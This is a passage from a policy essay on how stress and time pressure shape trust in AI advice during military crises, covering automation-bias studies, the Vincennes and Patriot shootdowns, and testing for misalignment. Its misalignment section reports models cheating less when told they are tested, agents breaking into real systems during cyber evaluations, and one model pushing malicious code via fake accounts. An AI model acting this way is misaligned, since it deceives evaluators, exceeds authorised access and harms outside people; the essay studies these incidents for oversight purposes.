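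The first experiment had 159 participants, who alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the countdown. When people saw the recommendation at the same time as the problem, they followed wrong or second-best advice 51 per cent of the time without the countdown and 56 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). People also kept their hurried habits after the countdown was removed, which would make its effect look smaller.

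In the second experiment, each of the 316 participants worked either with the countdown throughout or without it. This time, overreliance rose under time pressure when the recommendation came with the problem (p = 0.008). But these participants were about as accurate as those who had to answer before seeing the recommendation, and they were faster. Following the AI quickly led to some errors when its advice was bad but saved time when it was good.

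In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) found that people followed the AI more when they had longer to make their final decision. The effect of having more time to study the problem beforehand depended on the task.

The two results may be compatible. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and they tended to stick to it. Changing one's mind takes time, so a short deadline may favour whatever a person has in mind first. Haste would then increase reliance on the AI when its recommendation comes first and reduce it when the person's own answer does. In a crisis, a leader who has already formed a view might ignore a correct warning from an AI system, while one who starts from the system's assessment might never reconsider it.

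*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this explanation, although it did not study deadlines. People were less likely to follow AI advice if it arrived after they had reached a different answer, and more likely to follow it if they had asked for it. Experiments that measure how often people follow advice only among those who chose to consult the AI may therefore not show how people treat advice they did not request.

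### Larger errors from the same number of mistakes

Time pressure can also make errors worse without making them more common. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts did this first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. They faced a time limit on half the images.

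Some genetic tests work reliably only if tumour cells make up at least 25 per cent of a sample, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it correctly showed whether the sample met that threshold. In about 7 per cent of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert whose unaided estimate had been correct switched to an incorrect one after seeing a faulty AI estimate. These switches were no more frequent under the time limit, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

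The researchers described each final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × AI estimate

Here *w* is the weight the expert gives to the AI's estimate. Suppose the true figure is 20 per cent and the expert's own estimate is correct, but the AI's estimate is 40 per cent. The expert's final estimate is then 30 per cent if *w* is 0.5 and 32 per cent if *w* is 0.6. Each counts as one error because it is above 25 per cent, but the second is further from the truth. In the experiment, the AI's estimate carried more weight under the time limit.

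Many judgements in a crisis are also matters of degree, such as how likely an attack is or how many civilians are nearby. An official who gives slightly more weight to a wrong figure may make the same decision with more confidence, or order a larger strike.

### Rewards, feedback and haste

Most of the harm in these experiments came from people's inability to tell good advice from bad. In their third study, Shaw and Nave tried to improve people's judgment by paying some of the 450 participants for each correct answer and telling them immediately whether they were right.

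| | Followed correct advice | Followed faulty advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

People rejected faulty advice more than twice as often (42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0) and followed correct advice slightly more, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. Still, they followed faulty advice more often than they rejected it. Nobody in this study had a time limit, so it is unknown whether hurried people would have improved as much.

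The same people received both the reward and the feedback, so the study cannot show which one helped. Haduong and Smith (2024) provide a clue in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Their 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task at which people do little better than chance. They answered, saw the AI's verdict, and could then change their answer. The AI was wrong half the time, and participants learned whether they had been right only on two practice reviews.

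Each correct answer earned 50 cents. In one condition, people also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer, but the penalty did not make them more discriminating. In two of the three groups, it made them somewhat less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. This suggests that feedback may explain much of the effect in Shaw and Nave's study. The difference between the tasks could also explain the results. Anyone motivated to check the price of the ball can do so with simple arithmetic, but motivation helps little if there is no good way to check a hotel review.

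Leaders in a crisis have strong reasons to get decisions right, but they seldom find out quickly whether advice was correct. This makes their situation more like that of the people judging reviews than that of the people solving puzzles with feedback.

In another condition, Haduong and Smith paid the 50 cents only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. Under this deadline, people who also saw a chatbot's written explanation of the verdict were less likely to correct a wrong answer when the AI was right, and less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. Both declines were statistically significant, but in a fuller analysis only the decline in keeping right answers was clear. The chatbot could write an explanation for either verdict, so the explanations did not show whether a verdict was right.

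These people used only about 20 of the 30 seconds they had for each review, leaving time they could have spent checking. A leader who knows a deadline is close may likewise decide earlier than necessary.

According to *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), two older experiments had similar results. In a 2024 study by Tatasciore and Loft, people who assigned unmanned vehicles to missions with the help of automated advice noticed fewer of its errors when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25. In a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey, people who had 4.5 or 9 seconds to search X-rays of luggage agreed with many incorrect recommendations.

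Salatino and colleagues present the luggage study as a sign that time pressure may increase overreliance, whereas Rosbach and colleagues cite it as an example of people relying on automation less when they are short of time. Both can be right if hurried people follow less advice overall but still accept much of the advice that is wrong.

### Anxiety and passing the decision on

All of these experiments tested time pressure, not fear. The best-known evidence on anxiety concerns advice from other people. *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) reports eight experiments, which found that anxious people were more likely than calm ones to seek advice and rely on it.

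Anxious people were also worse at recognising poor advice and advisers with a conflict of interest, according to *jumpy and jonesing for guidance* (2012), a blog post about the article. The suggested reason is that anxiety lowers people's confidence in their own judgement, so any adviser looks better by comparison. Anger did not have the same effect. If this extends to AI, a frightened leader would consult the system more, follow its advice more and be worse at telling good advice from bad.

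These findings need independent confirmation. A Harvard investigation later concluded that Francesca Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, which she denies. Anxious people may also respond differently to advice from an AI system than to advice from a person.

A person under stress may also want someone else to decide. Janis and Mann's theory describes this as passing the buck, one of the ways people avoid a decision. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who tend to pass the buck also turn to AI. They asked 810 volunteers to judge whether ten statements about food were true. For each statement, the volunteers could choose to see ChatGPT's verdict, which was wrong on four of the ten.

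People with a strong tendency to leave decisions to others looked at the AI's verdict 33 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a weak tendency. They also said they relied on the AI more, and they spent a little less time on its explanations when they opened them. The link between this tendency and looking at the verdict was no longer quite statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI.

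Hypervigilance, the hurried and anxious pattern that Janis and Mann expected when time is running out, had no clear effect on any of these measures. However, the researchers measured these patterns with a questionnaire about people's usual habits and did not put anyone under stress, so the study cannot show that a crisis would make a leader hand decisions to a machine.

Salatino and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to play drone operators. In each scenario, they had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without advice from an AI. They then rated how responsible they felt, from −100 to 100.

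| Condition | Average responsibility rating |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 75.2 |
| With AI | 69.1 |
| 15 seconds to decide | 73.3 |
| 4 seconds to decide | 70.8 |

Both AI advice and the shorter deadline made people feel slightly less responsible, but it is less clear that either changed what they did. The type of scenario is the only factor that the researchers report as affecting attacks. Participants attacked in 96 per cent of cases where an attack was clearly justified, 60 per cent of morally difficult cases and 2 per cent of cases where it was clearly wrong. The researchers do not report how often participants followed wrong advice. If an officer did not answer in time, the next scenario began, and the published statistics imply that the analysis of attacks covers only 28 of the 36 participants. The study could therefore have missed a real effect of the deadline.

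### The Vincennes and the Patriots

Two well-known military disasters show why it is not enough to tell people to trust machines more, or less.

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the aircraft as it climbed, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them and took it for a fighter about to attack. According to the US Navy's inquiry, the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The inquiry suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led some of the crew to distort the data without realising it.

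Another possible explanation for the error is that the system had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a different aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate information about the wrong aircraft. Stress may therefore have been only part of the cause, and a clearer display might have prevented the confusion.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both of its crew. The Patriot's software had wrongly classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they accepted the classification. The British inquiry noted that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system. It also concluded that if the crew had held their fire,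 the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft, because the Tornado's flight path was about to change.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

The airliner could have been saved if the crew had trusted their display more, but the Patriot crew needed to be more doubtful of their information to spare the Tornado. Both crews had very little time to work out whether the information in front of them was reliable. Waiting might have helped the Patriot crew, but it could have killed them if the contact had been a real missile.

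The Patriot crew's superiors share the blame for the Tornado's loss. They had taught the crew to trust the system and had given them rules under which an unidentified contact could count as a missile, so automation bias in the crew is only part of the explanation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) similarly argues that some of the risk of military AI comes from decisions at the top of the organisation rather than from the individual operator.

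These cases are famous because they ended badly, so they cannot be used to estimate how often either kind of mistake happens. Few people remember the times a crew rightly overruled a wrong classification or accepted a correct one.

### From puzzles to trained officials

Experience is probably among the most important differences between officials and volunteers who solve puzzles for small payments. In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists with more years of practice relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates. *What is Human in Judgment?* found that people at the US Military Academy had a more accurate view of AI's abilities than the general public and were less prone to automation bias. This suggests that experiments on the public may overstate automation bias among trained officers.

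Knowledge of AI, as distinct from expertise in one's own job, is related to how people use its advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a person. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most.

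A foreign minister with 30 years in diplomacy but only a few months of using chatbots might therefore be at the most vulnerable stage of experience with AI. These studies tested cadets and members of the public, so they cannot establish how such a person would behave.

Thirty seconds per puzzle is a reasonable stand-in for the time pressure on a Patriot crew with a minute to decide, or on an officer who has to approve a long list of AI-generated targets. Results under that limit are a poor guide to how a cabinet with two days to consider an AI system's forecast would use it, because its members can ask for other evidence and argue with each other. The cabinet also has a harder problem than a puzzle with one right answer that a person can verify, because nobody can check in advance whether a threat will make an opponent back down.

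The chatbot's error rate is another difference. It was wrong on about half of Shaw and Nave's puzzles, and few governments would knowingly use a system that bad. Following a better system's advice would be safer on average, but people might also become less watchful. Salatino and colleagues cite earlier work that links higher reliability with greater overreliance on automation. An officer who has seen 200 correct classifications in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, but has had very little practice at noticing errors.

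## Deciding whether to trust an AI system during a conflict

An officer who accepts an AI system's recommendation relies on other people's earlier decisions to adopt the system and to set what it may do without human approval. All three decisions involve trust, but they allow very different amounts of time, so acute stress is unlikely to affect them equally.

### Adoption, authority and single recommendations

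| Decision | Example | Time it usually allows | Could acute stress affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a system | Installing an AI planning tool on a military network | Weeks to years | Probably not much |
| Giving it more authority in an emergency | Letting software that only recommended targets start attacking them | Minutes to days | Yes |
| Accepting one recommendation | Approving a single target | Seconds to hours | Yes, along with time pressure |

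Governments usually adopt weapons slowly. The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input. It generally requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before forces use it. Commercial AI models can arrive much faster. A January 2026 memo by the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, sets a 30-day target for adopting new ones.

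The body's acute response to a shock lasts far less than even 30 days. Officials who choose a system in the middle of a long war may be exhausted, but exhaustion is different from acute stress.

A government gives an AI system more authority when it removes a human approval step, moves the system to a new task or waives a test. It may have to make these decisions at the height of a crisis, and their effects can last much longer. An officer who wrongly accepts one recommendation may cause one disastrous strike, but wrongly removing the approval step exposes the country to every later mistake the system makes. Stress could therefore do the most damage when it affects decisions about authority, but the experiments on AI advice tested how people judge single recommendations.

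### What it takes to detect misalignment

Testers can sample an unreliable system's work to estimate how often it makes mistakes. A misaligned AI, which pursues aims that its users or developers did not intend, is harder to assess because it might behave well in tests and badly in a war. Evidence against misalignment comes from varied tests, outside evaluation and a record of use. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), the company uses a similar mixture of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

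Tests need to vary because a model may recognise some of them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that one of these models often considered whether it might be under test.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests and in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions. For these models the tests exaggerated the danger, which is safer than understating it but could still lead a government to reject a sound system.

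A newer model may behave differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began by saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected an earlier version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

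If the result holds up, it shows how a test could miss misalignment. A tester who runs the task ten times, with each run independent, has a 98 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of cheating if the rate is 34 per cent, but only 52 per cent if the rate is 7 per cent.

Outside evaluators can look for problems that a developer has missed or has reasons to play down, but they have often seen only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo points out that the problem arose well before outsiders usually test a model. A late test also reveals little about whether the company's own monitoring works. Apollo wants to do this work inside AI companies,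 so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is sound.

A record of use is the slowest kind of evidence to gather because serious misbehaviour may be rare. Suppose a misaligned system would act against its users in one of every 1,000 high-stakes decisions. Observers who watched 100 decisions would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no such act, and they would need to watch about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. At 50 decisions a day, that would take two months. Simulations could supply 3,000 decisions overnight, but they would help only if the system behaved in them as it does in real use.

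Even a long record of using an AI system may not include conditions like those of a conflict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with the company's earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, but it also lists limits to this case. A model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and some misalignment might appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than the company expects. Years of using a system for office work would give a government little evidence of how it behaves when it can direct weapons.

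### Weeks of work and months of waiting

A recent example gives some idea of how long it takes to review an AI developer's alignment tests. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, arranged to send staff to OpenAI from early December 2026 to do this. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, with a more complete assessment planned for early 2027.

Understanding a single failure can take months. During an AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work at the start of October, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). On 23 October, AISI (2026) published an investigation into why the model had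 acted this way.

Sometimes an AI system's failure goes unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after being told that they were in a simulation. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed some relevant transcripts, and the company discovered the fourth case, from January, only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

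| Task | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Transluce's first review of OpenAI's alignment tests | 6 weeks (planned) |
| AISI's pause before resuming most evaluations | 2 months |
| AISI's explanation of the July incident | 3 months |
| Anthropic's discovery of the January incident | 7 months |

More staff and computers could shorten some of this work. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that its first scan of the larger collection had flagged, which human readers could not have done in weeks. But the January incident stayed hidden because nobody had looked in the right place, not because reading was slow. Investigators also have to wait for rare events, and they often cannot design the next test until they understand the last result.

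These were peacetime schedules that included time spent negotiating access or rebuilding security, so a government at war might move faster. Still, a six-week review would have to start before a model's public release to finish within 30 days of it. An early start is possible because Transluce's agreement includes at least one unreleased model, although Transluce may not publish its results on such models.

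### When a test is worth the delay

Suppose a government at war can start using an AI system today or test it for ten days first. Let *q* be the chance that the system would betray its users, *d* the share of such cases that the test would catch, *L* the loss from a betrayal, and *C* the cost of the delay. The test is worth its delay if:

*q* × *d* × *L* > *C*

Without the test, the expected loss from betrayal is *q* × *L*. The test removes a share *d* of that loss, because the government would not use a system that failed it. If *q* is 0.05, *d* is 0.5 and *L* is 1,000, the expected loss falls from 50 to 25, so the test is worth 25. The units could be lives or anything else that measures both kinds of harm.

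If each day without the system causes a loss of 2, the loss over ten days is 20 and the test is worth running. At 5 a day the loss is 50, and the government should skip the test. The two choices are equally good at 2.5 a day.

A short test may be worthwhile even when a long one is not. Suppose the first two days of testing would catch 30 per cent of betrayals and the other eight days only another 20 per cent. A two-day test would then prevent an expected loss of 15 (0.05 × 0.3 × 1,000) and cause a loss of 10, even at the higher daily rate. A leader who considers only ten days of testing or none would miss this option.

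The formula leaves out false alarms. Suppose a sound system would be worth 60 to the government, and the test wrongly fails 10 per cent of sound systems. False alarms would then reduce the value of the ten-day test by an average of 0.95 × 0.1 × 60, or 5.7, from 25 to 19.3. The test would no longer justify a delay that loses the government 20. False alarms are a realistic concern because the models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in tests than in real use.

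The chance of betrayal, *q*, is the hardest number to estimate. If the loss from delay is 20 and there are no false alarms, the ten-day test is worth running only if *q* is above 4 per cent. Nobody can measure *q* that precisely. Two careful advisers who put it at 3 and 5 per cent would disagree about the test even if neither was panicking.

### Justified haste and mistaken haste

In each row of the table, the leader decides against the ten-day test. Whether that decision is right depends on how much harm the delay would actually cause and on what the leader believes.

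| True cost per day | Leader's belief | Test seems to be worth | Delay seems to cost | Skipping the test is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The true figures | 25 | 50 | Justified |
| 2 | Each day costs 5 | 25 | 50 | A mistake |
| 2 | A betrayal would cost 400, not 1,000 | 10 | 20 | A mistake |

An observer who saw only the decision could not tell these leaders apart. Their haste, like that of the president who accepts a ceasefire under bombardment, is evidence of poor judgement only if a calmer person with the same information would have chosen differently.

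Acute stress could plausibly cause both mistakes. Enemy attacks are much easier to notice than a hidden software flaw, so a leader whose attention has narrowed might overestimate the daily harm from the attacks. A leader might also neglect *L* because picturing how a betrayal would unfold takes imagination. The navigation experiments give this some support, since people who expected a shock planned less well. The delay-discounting experiments don't support it, since they found no overall effect of stress.

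These are inferences from experiments on other tasks. Stress could also make leaders too cautious. A frightened leader who has just heard that an AI system attacked real targets during a test might think of little else, and refuse a useful system or spend too long testing it.

### Limited use, or none

A stressed leader may also overlook a third option, limited use, just as the students in Keinan's study answered analogies before looking at all the choices. In limited use, the system might plan supply routes but have no connection to weapons. Suppose again that a sound system is worth 60 to the government and a misaligned one is worth nothing. Assume that limited use gives half the benefit and that a betrayal would do 100 in harm instead of 1,000. The table leaves out false alarms and subtracts 2 for each day of delay.

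| Choice | Average benefit | Expected loss from betrayal | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full use at once | 57 | 50 | 0 | 7 |
| Ten-day test, then full use if it passes | 57 | 25 | 20 | 12 |
| Limited use at once | 28.5 | 5 | 0 | 23.5 |
| No use | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Limited use is clearly best. If each day of delay subtracted 5, the total for testing would fall to −18. A leader who compared only testing and immediate full use would then be right to prefer full use, but would get 7 instead of the 23.5 available from limited use.

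If a sound system were worth only 40, immediate full use would be worth −12 and the ten-day test −7. Refusing the system would then be better than either, although limited use would still be worth 14. Limited use is less attractive when the benefits and dangers are hard to separate. For example, an air defence system that is not allowed to fire loses most of its value.

### From speed to misplaced trust

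Some writers on military AI think that faster conflict makes misplaced trust more likely. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, argues that commanders now have to act faster than experience or traditional decision-making allows, while their AI systems still misidentify objects and invent information. Applied to misaligned AI, the argument needs five steps:

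1. Machine-speed conflict leaves leaders less time to decide how far to trust an AI system.
2. Good evidence about misalignment takes longer to gather than such a conflict allows.
3. Leaders therefore decide with less evidence.
4. With less evidence, they trust the system too much instead of refusing it.
5. Some of the systems they trust are misaligned in ways that more time would have revealed.

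The first step holds for many single recommendations and for some decisions about authority, but political leaders can often decide at a slower pace than the fighting. The investigations of 2026 support the second step well. The third follows only if nobody gathered the evidence before the war. A government that had already tested the system for the job it now needs could use that evidence to decide quickly.

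The fourth step is the weakest, because a leader who knows little about a system could just as well refuse to rely on it. The leader might trust it anyway, out of habit or for fear that the opponent will automate first. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders develop judgement by exercising it, so repeated deference to AI gradually replaces it. They add that when commanders all use similar systems, nobody may notice what those systems miss. On this view, leaders become too trusting over years of routine use, and a crisis reveals the excess trust rather than causing it.

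The argument is mostly theoretical and is not based on following real commanders over time. The experiments on AI advice give limited support to the fourth step. People often followed bad advice, but time pressure did not reliably make them follow it more.

The fifth step is plausible, but nobody knows how often it would be true. The incidents at Anthropic and AISI show that capable models sometimes act outside the limits people set for them. But the incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic ran its models without the safeguards in the released versions. They are better evidence that *q* is above zero than that it is as high as 5 per cent.

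### Calm adoption and emergency waivers

One objection is that leaders seldom encounter an AI system for the first time in a crisis. Adoption takes months, and officials mostly decide on it in calm conditions. It can be slow even when officials are ordered to hurry. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. The 2023 directive also requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons against opponents who adapt. A weapon generally needs a new senior review if its algorithms or intended missions change substantially.

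One counterargument is that emergencies bring waivers and wider authority. Under the directive, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". This removes a second opinion, but the directive's separate testing requirements still apply.

The larger gap is in the directive's scope, which excludes cyber tools and systems that are not weapons, so an AI adviser that shaped a president's choices would need no approval under it. Some weapons are also exempt from the senior review, including systems that find and prioritise targets but leave the selection to an operator, and supervised defences that intercept incoming attacks on ships and bases.

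The January 2026 memo goes further and applies in peacetime. In it, the Secretary of War listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid use of AI, and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Officials were to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The memo does not define alignment, but The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* takes it to mean the alignment of AI systems.

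The memo came out seven weeks before the campaign against Iran began, so acute stress is a poor explanation for it. Officials can make haste a policy even when they are calm. This weakens the objection, because officials may adopt a system calmly without evaluating it carefully, but it also weakens the case that stress is the main danger.

The memo assumes that *C* is larger than *q* × *d* × *L* for military AI in general. That may well be true of software that drafts supply forms, where a betrayal would do little harm, but it is much less likely to be true of software that controls missiles. A general rule in favour of speed lets officials skip the calculation for every system, even those where it would give a different answer.

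A presidential memorandum of June 2026 named assurance, meaning confidence that AI is reliable and controllable, as one of its four pillars. But Kane and Chaudhry note that the memorandum did not make a particular office responsible for assurance or direct any funding to it.

The Decoder also describes a naval strategy for running AI models on warships, where they would have to work even if an enemy cut off communications. Before a war, an "AI War Council" would approve wartime changes to the rules on deployment and data sharing, so its members would not have to decide under acute stress. But the council cannot know what the emergency will be or which models the navy will have by then, so it may approve a change that looks reckless when war comes.

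### What has happened so far

There is no well-documented case in which a leader in an acute crisis gave a misaligned AI system more authority and the system then did serious harm. It is also unclear whether the Pentagon has ever waived its senior review for a weapon. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed to go through the review. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had required review or that some had received waivers.

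The campaign against Iran is the best-documented case of heavy reliance on AI in a war. The reported use of Claude to choose targets shows that the military trusted it with important work. But published accounts do not show that the model was misaligned or that anyone widened its authority under stress.

Two months into the war, the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to supply advanced AI models for its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the Pentagon for not expanding its capacity to evaluate the models accordingly. The Pentagon moved quickly and in wartime, but the change followed a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, not a battlefield emergency.

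Mackiewicz lists seven incidents in which automated or AI-assisted targeting is said to have contributed to civilian harm. Most of the failures involve misidentified people or vehicles, and one involves wrong coordinates. These would be errors, not cases of a system pursuing unintended aims. The list does not include how long anyone had to decide.

Concern about giving AI systems emergency authority rests partly on imagined scenarios. In one, a navy has used an AI system for a year to plan its supply routes. On the third day of a war, the admiral asks the minister for permission to let the system direct the ships' missiles if jamming cuts the fleet off from headquarters. An hour later, jamming cuts the fleet off. The minister has a year of good results from the system, but all of them concern fuel and food. Testing whether it can direct missiles would take ten days.

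If the fleet would probably be lost within those ten days, the minister may be right to agree, even with a 5 per cent chance of betrayal. If the ships could withdraw out of range, or the crews could direct the missiles themselves somewhat more slowly, waiting would be much less dangerous and agreeing could be a serious mistake. The minister would have to ask the admiral about those alternatives before the hour ran out.

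## Measures that protect deliberation

Measures to protect deliberation can prepare the decision-maker, improve the advice or lengthen the time available. A minister with an hour to decide about a fleet would be better placed after rehearsing that kind of decision, or with an adviser whose job was to ask about alternatives. It would help even more if the ships could withdraw and wait, giving the minister more time.

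### Practising under pressure

Stress inoculation training began in the early 1970s as a treatment for phobias. Versions for soldiers and other workers are often called stress-exposure training. Trainees learn what stress does to people, practise ways of coping such as relaxation, and then use these skills in increasingly realistic conditions.

*The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) pooled 37 studies with 1,837 participants. The last column of the table shows the paper's correlations converted into percentages, assuming equal groups and normally distributed scores.

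| Outcome | Correlation with training | Untrained people whom the average trained person outdoes |
|---|---|---|
| Less anxiety about the task itself | 0.51 | 88% |
| Less anxiety at the time in general | 0.37 | 79% |
| Better performance | 0.30 | 73% |

Training calmed people more than it improved their performance. Imagining the stressful situation reduced anxiety about the task more than acting it out did (0.61 against 0.27), but acting it out improved performance more (0.48 against 0.16). A minister who trained only through mental exercises could therefore feel much calmer without making much better decisions. The performance result rests on only 11 comparisons, one of them outside the laboratory.

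In pressure training, people practise a skill while something is at stake. *Facing the fear* describes an experiment in which 17 police officers had three one-hour sessions of handgun practice. Some shot at cardboard targets, while others faced an opponent who fired back with soap cartridges that hurt. Afterwards, only the officers who had trained on cardboard still shot worse when someone was shooting at them.

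Low, Sandercock and colleagues combined 14 studies of pressure training, covering 394 athletes, police officers and novices, in *Pressure Training for Performance Domains*. After they removed an outlier, the average benefit was 0.67 standard deviations, which would put the average trained person at about the 75th percentile of the comparison group. Only one study tested people again weeks or months later, so the benefit may fade before a crisis occurs.

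Shooting accurately is also very different from deciding whether to shoot. Yates, Klatzky and Young warn in *Cognitive Performance Under Stress* that nobody knows whether results from mild laboratory stressors hold under extreme stress. Low and colleagues cite evidence that training with mild anxiety still helps people under greater anxiety, but the increase in anxiety from training to war is much larger than from training to competition.

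A cheaper method is to teach people that a racing heart can help them perform. *Effectiveness of stress arousal reappraisal and stress-is-enhancing mindset interventions on task performance* (Bosshard and Gomez, 2024) found an average improvement of 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

George recommended realistic rehearsals for senior officials, so that they would do well the first time they had to manage a crisis. He also wanted each administration to pass on what it had learned to the next. The training studies suggest that rehearsals are worthwhile, although none tested heads of government. Rehearsals are of little use if the decision-makers send their deputies.

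### The US Navy's research after the Vincennes

In 1987, the captain of the American frigate *Stark* held fire because he did not think an approaching aircraft was a threat, and the attack that followed killed members of his crew. A year later, the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) explains that these two disasters led the Navy to start a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. The captains had made opposite mistakes, so teaching crews to fire either sooner or later would have made one of those mistakes more likely.

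The programme developed training and better displays. According to Hutchins and colleagues, an officer with complete data would use about twelve pieces of information to judge an aircraft's intentions, and two or three are rarely enough. Their display therefore showed how a contact's behaviour had changed over time as well as its latest readings. A record of the airliner's altitude might have helped the *Vincennes* crew see that it was climbing.

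Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, tested a prototype of the system with eight expert teams in simulated coastal operations. With the prototype, teams sent fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. These results are encouraging for preventing incidents like the *Stark*, but less informative about incidents like the *Vincennes*, where the crew needed to recognise that there was no threat.

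*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, reports that by 1999 the programme had found separate benefits from the training and the display. The researchers were then comparing eight six-person teams that had both with eight that had neither. The full training would have taken about twelve and a half hours, so they used a shorter version. Training of this length is practical for a ship's crew, whose members face similar problems repeatedly. A cabinet would need different exercises, because its next crisis may be unlike those a crew trains for.

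### Rest and handing over duties

George wanted leaders' doctors to watch for exhaustion in long crises, and to advise on sleep, sleeping pills and amphetamines. He deferred to specialists on the effects of lost sleep. Sleep loss is well known to slow reactions and cause lapses in attention, so the advice is sensible for a crisis that lasts days, but it does not help a president who has ten minutes to decide.

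Leaders can rest only if someone else can take over. If a leader and a deputy cover a post around the clock and overlap for an hour at each of two daily handovers, each works 13 hours and has 11 off. The overlap lets one brief the other, but some information will still be lost. The arrangement also fails if the deputy lacks the authority to act or the leader refuses to rest.

Bureaucracies tend to take decisions away from a sick official without removing him, according to an earlier study that George cites. He cites it in discussing James Forrestal, the first US secretary of defense, who became severely mentally ill in office. Such an informal handover may work when an illness develops over months, but in a fast crisis, officers might not know whose orders to follow. It is therefore safer to name a replacement beforehand and agree on who can call for the change.

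### Managing the advisers

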